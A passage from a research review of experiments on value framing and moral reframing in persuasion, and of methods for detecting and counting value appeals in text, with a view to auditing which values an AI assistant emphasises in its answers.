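The match between a frame's values and the audience's values also matters in group discussions. *Framing Public Discussion of Gay Civil Unions* reports an experiment in which 235 Americans, in 50 groups, discussed legal recognition for gay couples. The experiment presented the subject either as "homosexual marriage" and special rights or as "civil union" and equal rights. Every framing effect depended on whether the group was liberal, conservative or mixed.

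Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, asked which readers change how much weight they give to considerations and which change their beliefs. Students at Danish folk high schools, which offer non-degree courses, read a newspaper story about a bill to cut welfare benefits after six months. One version stressed getting people into jobs and the other stressed poverty. Both gave the same facts about the bill and briefly mentioned the other side's case. A control group read about terrorism instead.

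On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for the bill was 0.55 after the jobs story, 0.44 in the control group and 0.36 after the poverty story. The test statistics imply an effect size (d) of about 0.6 between the two stories, compared with 0.35 between the jobs story and the control group and 0.25 between the poverty story and the control group. Comparing the opposing frames with each other, rather than with the control group, therefore roughly doubled the effect, as the weighting model predicts.

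Readers of the jobs story rated work incentives as more important (reweighting) and blamed welfare recipients more for their situation (a change of belief). Slothuus then divided the readers by how many of six factual questions about politics they could answer, and separately by how strong their views on economic equality were.

| Readers | Number | Difference between the two stories | Route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
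| Least politically aware | 49 | 0.11, not significant | None found |
| Moderately aware | 69 | 0.31 | Reweighting and changed beliefs |
| Most aware | 88 | 0.16 | Reweighting |
| Weak equality values | 92 | 0.20 | Reweighting and changed beliefs |
| Strong equality values | 67 | 0.10, not significant | None found |

Slothuus had predicted this pattern. Readers can only reweight considerations they already have, and the least aware have few. The most aware have many but are quick to reject new claims, so a story can change their priorities more easily than their beliefs. Moderately aware readers understand the story and resist its claims less than the most aware do. People with strong values already know which consideration matters most to them.

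The groups are small, though, and a difference of 0.11 among 49 people is compatible with no effect or with one as large as that among the most aware readers. The "strong values" group also combined committed egalitarians with committed opponents of redistribution. The poverty story suits egalitarians and the jobs story suits opponents of redistribution, so each side may have responded only to the story that fit its values. Slothuus acknowledges that, on a more detailed account, strong values should mainly block frames that conflict with them.

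That would help reconcile Slothuus with Shen. A reader who shares a message's value may already support its conclusion, so the message can't persuade them further. The easiest reader to persuade would be someone who holds the value but has not yet connected it with the policy.

### Arguing through the other side's values

Moral reframing tries to persuade a policy's opponents by arguing for it in terms of values they hold. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer based the technique on Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals tend to emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives say that all five matter.

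In experiments published in 2013, Feinberg and Willer found that ordinary moral appeals about the environment divided liberals and conservatives, but that appeals based on purity almost eliminated the divide. Six further studies in 2015 covered same-sex marriage, universal health care, military spending and making English the official language. People who tried to persuade the other side generally argued from their own values, even when offered a cash prize for being persuasive. Arguments rewritten to fit the opponents' values usually worked better.

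Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, consider the 2015 results mixed. They object that the design did not allow for conservatives who respond to care and fairness too. In their own experiment, 375 people gave opinions on nine issues before and after reading short arguments. On same-sex marriage, for example, one argument was that stable relationships make society stable, and another was that a ban is discrimination. Arguments from care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, whereas arguments from loyalty, authority and purity moved only conservatives. How strongly people endorsed a set of values also predicted which arguments moved them. However, the arguments differed in content as well as in the values they appealed to, so some of the effect may come from the content.

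Reframing arguments about political candidates has had mixed results. In Voelkel and Feinberg's *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, an argument that Donald Trump had been disloyal reduced conservatives' support for him more than an argument about fairness did. In the second of the paper's two studies, the interactions testing whether arguments worked better when they matched the audience's values were marginal on one measure and not significant on the other two. In a different experiment, which Jansson and Strimling review, progressive candidates who used the language of loyalty and tradition gained conservative support without losing liberal support.

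Recent evidence on the environment, where the technique began, is discouraging. Wolsko and colleagues (2016), in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, found that conservatives became more favourable to conservation when appeals presented it as patriotic. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated the work in two preregistered studies. Appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives in either study. *Examining Intended and Unintended Effects of Morally Framed Climate Messages* (2024) describes a preregistered test of five moral frames on 715 US adults. Messages that matched a reader's values did no better, but readers rated mismatched messages as less effective.

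Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, offer a plausible explanation for some of these failures. Earlier researchers had usually inferred people's values from their politics. In three experiments with 3,455 people in total, Reinero and colleagues instead measured each participant's top moral value and found that it was care and compassion for most liberals and most conservatives. Climate messages tailored to a person's actual top value modestly increased concern and support for climate policy across the political spectrum. Messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives.

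Conservatives aren't always the ones who respond to moral framing. In a study reported in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, changing the moral emphasis of a message shifted liberals' support for AI but left conservatives' attitudes unchanged.

The broadest review, by Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), combined 702 experiments with 206,482 participants on matching messages to people's goals, needs and values. According to Jansson and Strimling, research shows that matching can change attitudes, intentions and behaviour, especially when it targets such motives. Goals and needs are broader than moral values, so the review supports matching in general more than it supports moral reframing. *Forced to Face the Truth* (Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, 2026) covers a related technique, reminding people of the moral side of a choice. The average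 effect was 0.24 on a scale almost identical to d, and 12% of studies found a significant backfire. Reminders about consequences worked particularly well, while reminders about what other people approve of were more likely to backfire.

A matching effect can also arise largely because mismatched messages reduce support. Suppose a matched message raises support by 0.05 standard deviations compared with a neutral text, and a mismatched one lowers it by 0.15. An experiment comparing the two will show a matching effect of 0.2, three quarters of which comes from the mismatched message. The climate results look rather like this. In that case, a wrong guess about a user's values would reduce an assistant's influence by more than the small amount a correct guess would add.

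### One value, opposite conclusions

Reframing replaces one value with another, but opponents can also claim the same value for their own side, as in the voucher debate. Nelson and colleagues call this value poaching. They gave 503 people one of two versions of a news story about a rally planned by HomeFirst, an invented anti-immigrant group. Both versions appealed to free expression and democracy, and shared sentences such as "Freedom of expression goes both ways". One version presented these values as reasons to allow the rally, because every group may speak and voters should hear all views. The other presented them as reasons against it, because the rally would frighten immigrants' supporters into silence.

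Opposition to the rally was 19.6% after the first version and 37.1% after the second. Average support on a seven-point scale was 4.86 after the first and 4.04 after the second, an effect size (d) of about 0.4. Students tolerated the rally more than other participants did, but the frames affected both groups about equally.

In the weighting model, the story changed people's evaluations far more than their weights, meaning the importance they gave each value. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how well allowing or banning the rally would uphold each value. On free expression, allowing it scored 2.27 points higher than banning it in the first group and 1.46 points higher in the second. On democracy, the gap was 1.84 points in the first group and 0.77 in the second. The importance people gave to free expression hardly differed, at 6.00 and 5.76 out of 7.

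Nelson and colleagues estimate that these judgments carried about half of the frame's indirect effect on opinion. They acknowledge that their statistical model cannot prove that the judgments came first, since people may have turned against the rally and then decided that it was bad for democracy. Beliefs about the facts also changed. The second group was more likely to expect people to be afraid to speak up for immigration, which their version of the story had emphasised.

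Counting appeals to freedom would give the two stories almost the same score, although one of them nearly doubled opposition to the rally. So a measure of an assistant's value emphasis has to record which conclusion each value supports. That may matter less on some issues, since the opposing equality messages about vouchers did not lead to different opinions.

### Shared values in online discussions

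All these experiments used prepared messages. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied ordinary conversations from 2013 to 2015 on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. A language model labelled each comment for 19 basic values, such as achievement and concern for others, and the researchers calculated how far apart poster and commenter were on the values both had mentioned.

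Over whole conversations, each additional standard deviation of distance between the values a commenter expressed and the poster's values was associated with about one-third lower odds of a delta (a coefficient of −0.38). Distance in the opening exchange had no significant association (−0.10). Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh interpret the difference as a sign that successful commenters come to stress values the poster cares about, but the margins of error on the two coefficients overlap, so the contrast is less clear than it looks. In a separate sample, commenters were slightly more successful with posters whose values resembled those the commenters expressed elsewhere, and departing from their usual values did not help them. Each additional standard deviation of distance in that sample was associated with about 8% lower odds.

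This correlation cannot establish that matching values persuades people. Persuasion could instead produce the match, because a poster who is being persuaded may begin to write like the commenter, and the final measure covers everything both have written. A third factor could also produce both. A patient, well-informed commenter may notice what the poster cares about and also have better arguments, and an open-minded poster may be easier both to agree with and to persuade. Conversations that ended in a delta were longer, at 3.8 comments compared with 2.6 in the main sample, which gave the pair more time to find common ground. The researchers chose not to adjust for length, because alignment may develop through longer exchanges.

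The labelling might add to the problem. The model's input for each comment included the whole preceding conversation, so it could have labelled growing agreement as shared values. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to assign value appeals at random while keeping the arguments the same. The forum users had also asked to have their minds changed, unlike most people who ask a chatbot a question.

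### What to expect among an assistant's users

An assistant's framing is most likely to influence users who know something about the issue, have no firm ranking of the values involved, and already accept the value the assistant stresses. Users who hold strong opposing values or are angered by the answer will probably resist it. Users who already agree with the answer's conclusion can't shift much further toward it. Those who know least about politics are harder to predict. They hardly responded to Slothuus's news story, but they can ask an assistant to explain whatever they don't understand.

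If Jansson and Strimling are right, an assistant that habitually stresses care and fairness will influence users across the political spectrum, and one that stresses loyalty or authority will mainly influence conservatives. An assistant that adapts to its users will often guess wrong if it infers from one remark that a user is conservative and starts to write about purity and patriotism. Reinero and colleagues' results suggest that a mismatched answer may push the user away from the position it supports. The assistant is more likely to match the values of users who state them outright.

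*Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* reports that moral appeals persuaded better than non-moral ones when people's existing attitudes rested on moral concerns, and worse when they did not. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments, with between 1,015 and 2,151 participants each, on messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Both moral and non-moral messages persuaded people, but the moral ones made their attitudes rest more on moral concerns, and the non-moral ones less. The researchers warn that people with more moralised attitudes may be less willing to compromise. An AI assistant's moral and non-moral arguments against street cameras could therefore produce equal opposition, but the moral argument could leave users much less willing to accept a smaller scheme.

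Some effects may appear only when users talk to other people. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which liberals were less willing to share a cause they agreed with if the message relied on conservative values. An experiment with an assistant should therefore measure several outcomes besides average opinion.

| Outcome | Question for users | What an unchanged average could hide |
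| --- | --- | --- |
| Range of thought | "What comes to mind about this issue?" | Users consider fewer things |
| Weights | "How important is privacy here?" | Users reach the same verdict on different grounds |
| Beliefs | "How likely are the cameras to cut crime?" | The answer changed what users take to be true |
| Link between value and policy | "Would cameras make residents more free or less?" | Users see the same value as favouring the other side |
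| Moral conviction | "Is this a question of right and wrong? Would you accept a compromise?" | Users have become less flexible |
| Reaction to the answer | "Did it annoy you? Was it convincing?" | Some users moved towards the answer and others away |
| Willingness to share | "Would you pass this on?" | Users agree in private but keep quiet |

Assessors should ask about users' values before the conversation, preferably some days before, as Shen and Slothuus did, because the assistant's answer could change the values users report. They also need more participants to compare kinds of user than to estimate an average effect. If a frame moves half the users by 0.3 and the other half by 0.1, detecting the difference of 0.2 takes about 1,600 people per group, four times as many as detecting an average effect of the same size.

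## Detecting which values a text appeals to

In the experiments on value frames, researchers wrote the texts themselves, so they knew which value each one appealed to. An assessor has to work this out from an assistant's answers, which may number in the thousands. This requires a list of values, a rule for labelling passages, and people or software to apply the rule.

Asking the assistant which values it favours would be quicker than analysing its text, but its answer may not match what it writes. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which values advice on a dilemma should encourage, then had them write the advice. The stated values and the advice scored between 0.44 and 0.48 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with about 0.3 for random labels. Another language model labelled the values in the advice, so labelling errors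 may explain part of the mismatch.

### Choosing the list of values

Much recent work uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. His 1992 version has ten values, including security, power, self-direction and benevolence. The 2012 version divides them into 19, for example by separating personal from societal security. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Self-direction and security are on opposite sides, which fits the way they conflict in a dispute over street cameras.

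The main alternative to Schwartz's list of values is Moral Foundations Theory, on which Feinberg and Willer based moral reframing. In *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) preferred Schwartz's list for political text because it includes goals that are not specifically moral, such as power, and because its circular arrangement predicts which values should appear together, so researchers can test their labels against it. They also preferred it because it has been supported by evidence from more than 80 countries, while the cross-cultural evidence for moral foundations is more mixed. Scharfbillig and colleagues consider moral foundations well suited to finding moralised language. An assessor who wants to compare an assistant's answers with the messages used in persuasion experiments may also prefer moral foundations, because many of those experiments used them.

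Neither list has a category for privacy. The nearest of Schwartz's 19 values is probably "self-direction: action", the freedom to determine one's own actions. Public cost fits even less well. Under the definitions in Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a competition web page, a sentence about costs can count as "power: resources", but only if cost is an important part of the argument. A complaint that spending on cameras is out of control would therefore get this label, even though "power" describes a taxpayer's concern poorly, while the bare statement that cameras cost $1.5 million a year would get no label.

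A third option is to build the list from the texts, as Anthropic did when it found labels such as "healthy boundaries" in Claude's conversations. This can reveal values that no theory includes. But a different sample may produce a different list, which makes assistants hard to compare. Near-synonyms can also split one value's count among several labels.

Software can make it easier to switch between lists of values. *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text* (de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2026) describes a system in which language models define the values in any value theory from its founding texts, label passages with those values, and grade how strongly each passage supports or resists them. *MoVa* (2025) brings together 13 datasets covering four frameworks, which assessors can use to test a detector on more than one list. For a particular issue, it seems sensible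 to start from an established list and add missing values, such as privacy, with written definitions. The assessor should do this before reading the assistant's answers, or they may choose categories that produce the result they expect.

### What counts as an appeal

Most detectors label one sentence at a time. Sentences are easy to count, but an argument often runs across several, and it is unclear which value a sentence such as "That is too high a price" appeals to without the sentence before it. Annotators should therefore see the whole answer even if they label each sentence separately.

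Detecting value appeals requires distinguishing three ways a text can refer to a value, of which only the third is an appeal in the full sense. The text can mention the value ("The council discussed safety"), endorse it ("Everyone deserves to feel safe"), or use it to support a conclusion ("Everyone deserves to feel safe, so the city should add cameras").

In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) applied a similar distinction to German texts. They searched for passages containing words such as "freedom" or "guilt", then had two annotators decide whether each passage used a moral value to justify a demand. One passage counts as an appeal because the writer accuses a mayor of ignoring child poverty while spending on prestige projects, and calls for politicians to be held accountable. Another passage also mentions child poverty but is not an appeal, because the writer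 only reports that researchers collected data on it.

The annotators' agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Only 18% of the passages in the training and development data contained an appeal, so counting value words would have greatly exaggerated the number of appeals. When three experts reread the supposedly neutral passages in the test set, they found 278 appeals that had been missed. Almost half of the demands in the corpus were implicit, which makes them easy to overlook. For example, a complaint that women earn less than men can imply a demand for equal pay.

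Rakshit and colleagues first identify the values in a piece of advice, then label direction, meaning whether the advice encourages each value, discourages it or discusses it neutrally. Two people agreed well, with kappas of 0.75 for presence and 0.81 for the combined label. The ValuesML corpus instead labels each value as "attained" or "constrained", depending on whether the text describes something that fulfils the value or holds it back.

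Neither label indicates which side of a dispute the value supports. "Cameras threaten our freedom" describes freedom as constrained, but the writer endorses freedom and uses it to argue against cameras. As with the two HomeFirst rally stories, the assessor needs a separate label for the conclusion.

Finally, annotators should record whose appeal it is. Becker and colleagues label the person or group making a demand, but found only 0.42 such labels per appeal on average, because texts often leave the speaker implicit. An assistant may be speaking for itself, reporting someone else's argument or repeating the user's words. Suppose a user asks about cameras and receives this invented answer:

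> You asked whether more cameras would make your street safer. Car thefts fell by 15% in the first year on the streets where the city already has cameras. Civil-liberties groups object that people should be free to walk through their city without being recorded. But families need to feel safe where they live, which is a strong reason to add more cameras.

| Sentence | Schwartz value | Attained or constrained | Use of the value | Whose appeal |
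| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Question about safety | Security: personal | Unclear | Mention | None; repeats the user's concern |
| 2. Fall in thefts | Security: societal | Attained | Mention, perhaps an implicit appeal | The assistant's, if any |
| 3. Objection to recording | Self-direction: action | Constrained | Supports opposing cameras | Civil-liberties groups' |
| 4. Families' safety | Security: societal | Attained | Supports adding cameras | The assistant's |

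Under Touché's definitions, security is personal when it concerns individuals, their families and their friends, and societal when it concerns a wider group. The first sentence is personal because it is about the user's own street. The fourth mentions families and where they live, but it is societal because it refers to families in general. The second is the hardest to label because it states a fact without calling on anyone to value safety, yet it also serves as evidence for cameras in an answer that goes on to favour them.

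If the assessor counts every reference to a value, security outnumbers self-direction three to one. The count is one each if they include only clear appeals, and one to zero in favor of security if they include only appeals in the assistant's own voice. It is better to report quoted appeals separately than to discard them, because an assistant can frame an issue through its choice of whom to quote.

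### The ValuesML corpus and the ValueEval'24 task

Researchers need text labelled by people to train and test a detector. The largest collection labelled for Schwartz's values is ValuesML, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated. It contains 74,231 sentences from 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from party manifestos, in nine languages. Scharfbillig and colleagues recruited 66 annotators with research experience in values. The annotators highlighted passages, chose among the 19 values and marked each value they chose as attained, constrained or undecided. Expert curators then settled disagreements.

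The teams picked articles for the corpus by whether they looked likely to contain values, rather than at random, because experts' time was limited and many news articles contain none. Even so, only about half of the sentences have a value label. About 6% have more than one, partly because the guidelines told annotators to prefer the dominant value. Most values appeared more often as attained than as constrained. Security was the exception, and Scharfbillig and colleagues think this may be because political texts often describe threats.

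In ValueEval'24, a competition that Touché ran on this corpus, teams had to detect the values in each sentence and then say whether each was attained or constrained. The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines precision (the share of a detector's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds). A perfect detector scores 1. The overall score, macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for the 19 values, so rare values count as much as common ones.

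The best entry scored 0.39 for detecting values, compared with 0.24 for a simple trained classifier and 0.06 for random guessing. Telling whether a value was attained or constrained was easier, with a best score of 0.83. In detecting individual values, the best entry did best on concern for nature (0.63) and detected no appeals to humility (0.00). It scored 0.49 on societal security but only 0.27 on "self-direction: action". If a detector misses more appeals to freedom than to safety, an assistant that balances the two will appear to favour safety.

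### Trained classifiers and language models

The winning entry read the texts in their original languages. The best competition scores on the English translation were about 0.28, and later systems have improved on them modestly. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, compared classifiers trained on ValuesML with language models given only instructions and one-line definitions. Their best trained classifier, which also read the surrounding document and some fuller descriptions of the values, scored 0.314. The best language models scored 0.241, even though the largest had 123 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the trained classifier had 184 million.

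Providing the whole document improved the trained classifiers' scores by 2.5 to 3.8 points out of 100, but generally did not help the language models. Fuller descriptions of the values usually helped both. When Yeste and Rosso replaced the relevant descriptions with random ones, the language model they tested lost nearly all the benefit, while the trained classifier kept most of it. The descriptions could also cause errors. Given one about societal security, a classifier correctly labelled a sentence about immigration and living standards, but wrongly assigned the same value to another sentence in that article.

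This comparison does not show that language models are poor annotators in general. The trained classifiers could pick up the annotators' habits from nearly 45,000 sentences labelled under the same guidelines, while the language models saw no labelled examples. The language models also dated from 2024 and early 2025 and were much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

Language models have done better in other tests. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) compared leading models with human annotators at identifying moral foundations in more than 100,000 texts. The models performed about as well as the best annotators, missing fewer moral values but raising slightly more false alarms. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model's ratings of 4,503 posts were closer to the annotators' average than a typical annotator's were, with a typical error of 1.45 compared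 with 1.74. Averages are easier to predict than one person's labels because individual quirks partly cancel out.

Using fewer categories also helps. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) grouped the 19 values into broad categories and reached 0.58 on the easiest pair, growth and self-protection. Self-direction falls under growth and security under self-protection, so even these categories could distinguish some appeals to freedom from appeals to safety. But they would also combine security with power, which an assessor might want to keep separate.

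### How far people disagree

A detector's score depends on the human labels used to test it, and people often disagree about which values a text expresses. In ValuesML, agreement between annotators was 0.486 for the 19 values and 0.546 for the original ten, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.667. With 19 values, agreement ranged from 0.340 in the German team to 0.680 in the Greek team. Scharfbillig and colleagues calculated these figures only where two annotators had marked overlapping passages, so the figures leave out many disagreements over whether a passage expressed any value at all.

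Many of the disagreements between annotators are reasonable. For example, one sentence in the corpus says that changing the tests for bus drivers would bring in more qualified drivers and get children to school safely. One annotator labelled it as concern for others' welfare and another as societal security. The teams also differed greatly in how readily they saw values: 86% of Hebrew sentences have a label, compared with 30% of English and French ones. Some of that gap may reflect the texts, but it is not good evidence that Hebrew news appeals to values nearly three times as often.

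Ordinary readers agree less than these experts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 social media posts for the 19 values on a scale from 0 to 6. Everyone who saw the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it expressed concern for others and not tradition, but they disagreed about humility. The researchers measured how similarly each pair of people who rated the same post ordered the values. The average rank correlation was only 0.201, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation.

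The measure makes agreement look worse than it is. If two people each see one value in a post, but different ones, their correlation is −0.05 even though they agree that 17 other values are absent. The calculation also excludes posts in which both people see no values, even though they agree perfectly on those. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend using these correlations only for comparison.

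| Individual raters compared with | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, with no training on the task | 0.165 |
| Another rater | 0.201 |
| The average of other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, trained on high-agreement posts | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to the individual rater | 0.334 |

Raters also seemed to project their own values onto the posts. For 8 of the 19 values, including both kinds of security and both kinds of self-direction, how strongly raters held the value predicted how they rated posts for it. An annotator who prioritizes safety and one who prioritizes freedom might therefore label the same answer about cameras differently. Training may reduce the problem, since Scharfbillig and colleagues found only weak and unsystematic links between their experts' own values and their labels. An assessor can check for this projection by surveying annotators about their values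 and recruiting people with different priorities.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that annotators agree less on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness. Arguments appealing to those first three values also moved only conservatives in Jansson and Strimling's experiment, so an assessor may measure an assistant's appeals to conservative users least reliably. Keeping each annotator's labels, instead of only the majority's, at least makes this uncertainty visible.

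### Which values models confuse

Labelling errors biased towards one value can distort an assistant's apparent value profile, while random errors add noise. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, asked language models to rank the three values that best fitted each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Across the 20 models that reliably followed the instructions, the first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was in the top three 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9% of first choices right.

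These scores are much higher than the ValueEval'24 scores, but the task was easier. Every text had one correct value, and the researchers kept only texts on which two other models had agreed. Each text then received labels from two human annotators. At least one annotator matched the models' label for 95% of the texts, but the two annotators agreed with each other on only 62.4%.

About half of the models' errors confused values that are neighbours on Schwartz's circle. Several confusions went mostly one way:

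| Correct value | Mistaken for | How often | Reverse mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism (care for everyone) | Benevolence (care for people close by) | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Models also tended to mislabel security as power, treating protection as control. An answer saying that cameras help enforce the law could therefore be counted as security, while one about police protecting a neighbourhood could be counted as power. Across the whole test, the combined errors overstated the values Schwartz groups under openness to change, which include self-direction, by 4.9 percentage points and understated tradition, conformity and security together by 3.0 points.

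Models differed greatly in how often they made each confusion. One labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while the best model made few such mistakes. An assessor who changes the labelling model halfway through a study could mistake a difference between labelling models for a change in the assistant. Assessors should test each model on the values that matter for their question, and try definitions that address known confusions.

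### From labels to counts

Even a detector with a respectable score for individual sentences can give wrong totals and comparisons. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, give an example in which a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. A classifier finds half of the sentences that contain the value, a true positive rate of 0.50. It also wrongly labels 5% of those that don't, a false positive rate of 0.05. With 1,000 sentences of each kind, the results are:

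| | Manifestos | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences that contain the value | 140 | 60 |
| Correctly labelled | 70 | 30 |
| Wrongly labelled | 43 | 47 |
| Total labelled | 113 (11.3%) | 77 (7.7%) |

The average of the two shares is nearly right, at 9.5% instead of 10%. But the gap has shrunk from 8 percentage points to 3.6. The reason is clear from the formula for each reported share:

reported share = true positive rate × real share + false positive rate × (1 − real share)

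When the error rates are the same in both groups, subtracting one reported share from the other gives:

reported gap = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × real gap = 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 points

The same thing could happen when an assessor compares an assistant's answers with an encyclopedia. The detector would miss more than half of the difference in value emphasis, and labelling more text would not correct this error.

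The count also depends on a threshold. A trained classifier gives each sentence a probability for each value and assigns the label if that probability is above the threshold. On the ValuesML test sentences, the default threshold of 0.5 produced 39% too few labels, while thresholds chosen to maximise macro-F1 produced 28% too many. F1 doesn't count sentences correctly left unlabelled, so for a rare value, a classifier scores higher by labelling generously.

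Yeste and Rosso got much more accurate totals by choosing a threshold for each value so that, on a separate sample, the classifier assigned that value as often as the annotators had. This brought the total within 1% of the annotators' and left macro-F1 almost unchanged, but the method requires new text to resemble that sample. Within single languages, the total was still off by 16.5% on average, and the measured differences between languages were about 40% too small.

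Labels from a language model can be further off. Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, overcounted values by 61% or 86% depending on the set-up, and undercounted them by 54% after training on the corpus. With one set-up, it also reversed a difference between manifestos and news. Annotators found stimulation (the value of novelty and excitement) in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, but the model found it in 1.7% and 4.9%. A stronger model may well do better, but its labels would need to be compared with human labels to confirm that.

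### Correcting the comparison

If the error rates are known and equal in both groups, simple arithmetic recovers the real shares, which are (11.3 − 5) ÷ 0.45 = 14% for manifestos and (7.7 − 5) ÷ 0.45 = 6% for news. But in the real corpus, this method inflated differences between manifestos and news by up to 3.9 times, because the error rates were not equal. For example, the classifier wrongly detected concern for all people in 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lacked it, but in only 2.8% of the news sentences that lacked it. Error rates may also differ between an assistant's answers and an encyclopedia, since the two have different styles.

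A better method, called prediction-powered inference, uses hand-labelled documents from each group to correct the detector's estimates. Suppose a detector flags a security appeal in 11.3% of an assistant's sentences. In a random sample of its answers, the detector flags 11% of sentences and annotators flag 13.5%, so the assessor adds 2.5 points and estimates 13.8%. For the encyclopedia, the detector flags 7.7% of sentences overall. In a sample, it flags 8% and annotators flag 6.5%, so the assessor subtracts 1.5 points and estimates 6.2%. The corrected gap is 7.6 points, up from 3.6.

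Yeste and Rosso tested the method on differences between languages. The annotators' own labels showed 126 statistically clear differences. Counting with the matched thresholds detected 49% of them, and the correction, applied to averaged probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, detected 86%. Using the hand-labelled documents alone, without a classifier, detected 74%, though the estimates were less accurate on average. An assessor with limited time may therefore learn more from carefully labelling a small sample than from automatically labelling every answer.

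The method needed about 58 labelled documents per language to find 86% of the clear differences. With about 22 it found 60%, and with about six it did worse than counting. The documents averaged 28 sentences, so 22 of them contain as much text as roughly 150 four-sentence answers. The assessor may need fewer than 150 answers, because sentences from different answers are less repetitive than sentences from one article. Even so, 20 short answers would probably be too few.

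The correction also reproduces the annotators' labeling habits. Each language in ValuesML had its own team, so some of the differences the correction recovered between languages may have come from the teams. To avoid this, the same people should label both the assistant's answers and the baseline text, in mixed order and without knowing which is which.

### Intent, accuracy and effect

Value labels describe a text's content, and Scharfbillig and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence of the writer's intentions. An assistant's frequent appeals to security may come from its training, an operator's instructions or its users' questions. Yeste and Rosso recommend using detectors only to study large collections of text, not to profile individuals.

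The labels also don't show whether an answer is accurate, so the assessor has to check the facts separately. In the camera example, "Car thefts fell by 15%" and "Car thefts fell by 50%" would both be labeled "societal security, attained", though only the first is true.

A detector also can't measure an answer's effect on readers. Shen's two articles on stem cell research would get very different labels, but their readers' average support for funding hardly differed. A rare appeal might matter more than a common one if it comes in the closing sentence. To measure these effects, researchers have to show people the answers and test what they think.

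## Auditing which values an assistant emphasises

An audit starts with the choice of questions, because even a perfect detector would give the wrong result if the assessor ran it on answers that users never see. The assessor then decides how often to repeat each question, what to tell the assistant about the person asking, who will label the answers, and which baseline text to compare them with. The assessor should record these choices before collecting any answers, because someone who dislikes the result can nearly always switch to another baseline.

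### Choosing questions and collecting answers

In October 2026, the research and design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The gap is far too large to be chance, so the two models seem to lean differently when forced to choose. But the result is weak evidence about default framing, because few people ask this way.

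Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked where candidates stood. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds that people were much more likely to want help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A realistic set of questions would therefore consist mostly of requests for information, with some for advice on obscure contests, about which voters have probably heard few competing frames.

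The wording of the questions matters as much as the topics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which covers 100 topics in five versions ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. One of the neutral versions reads "What role does the border play in security, humanitarian concerns, and economic interests?" This gives the model three considerations to discuss, with security first. An assessor who wants to know which values an assistant raises unprompted should ask a more open question, such as "What should I know about border policy?"

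Assistants rarely give the same answer twice, so the assessor has to repeat questions, but extra repeats add less information than extra questions. Suppose the assessor can collect 400 answers to measure how often an assistant appeals to security, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5 on this measure. With m answers per question, the sample is equivalent to 400 ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × 0.5) independent answers. Asking 20 questions 20 times each is equivalent to only 38 independent answers, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, while asking 200 questions twice each is equivalent to 267, with a margin of about 6 points.

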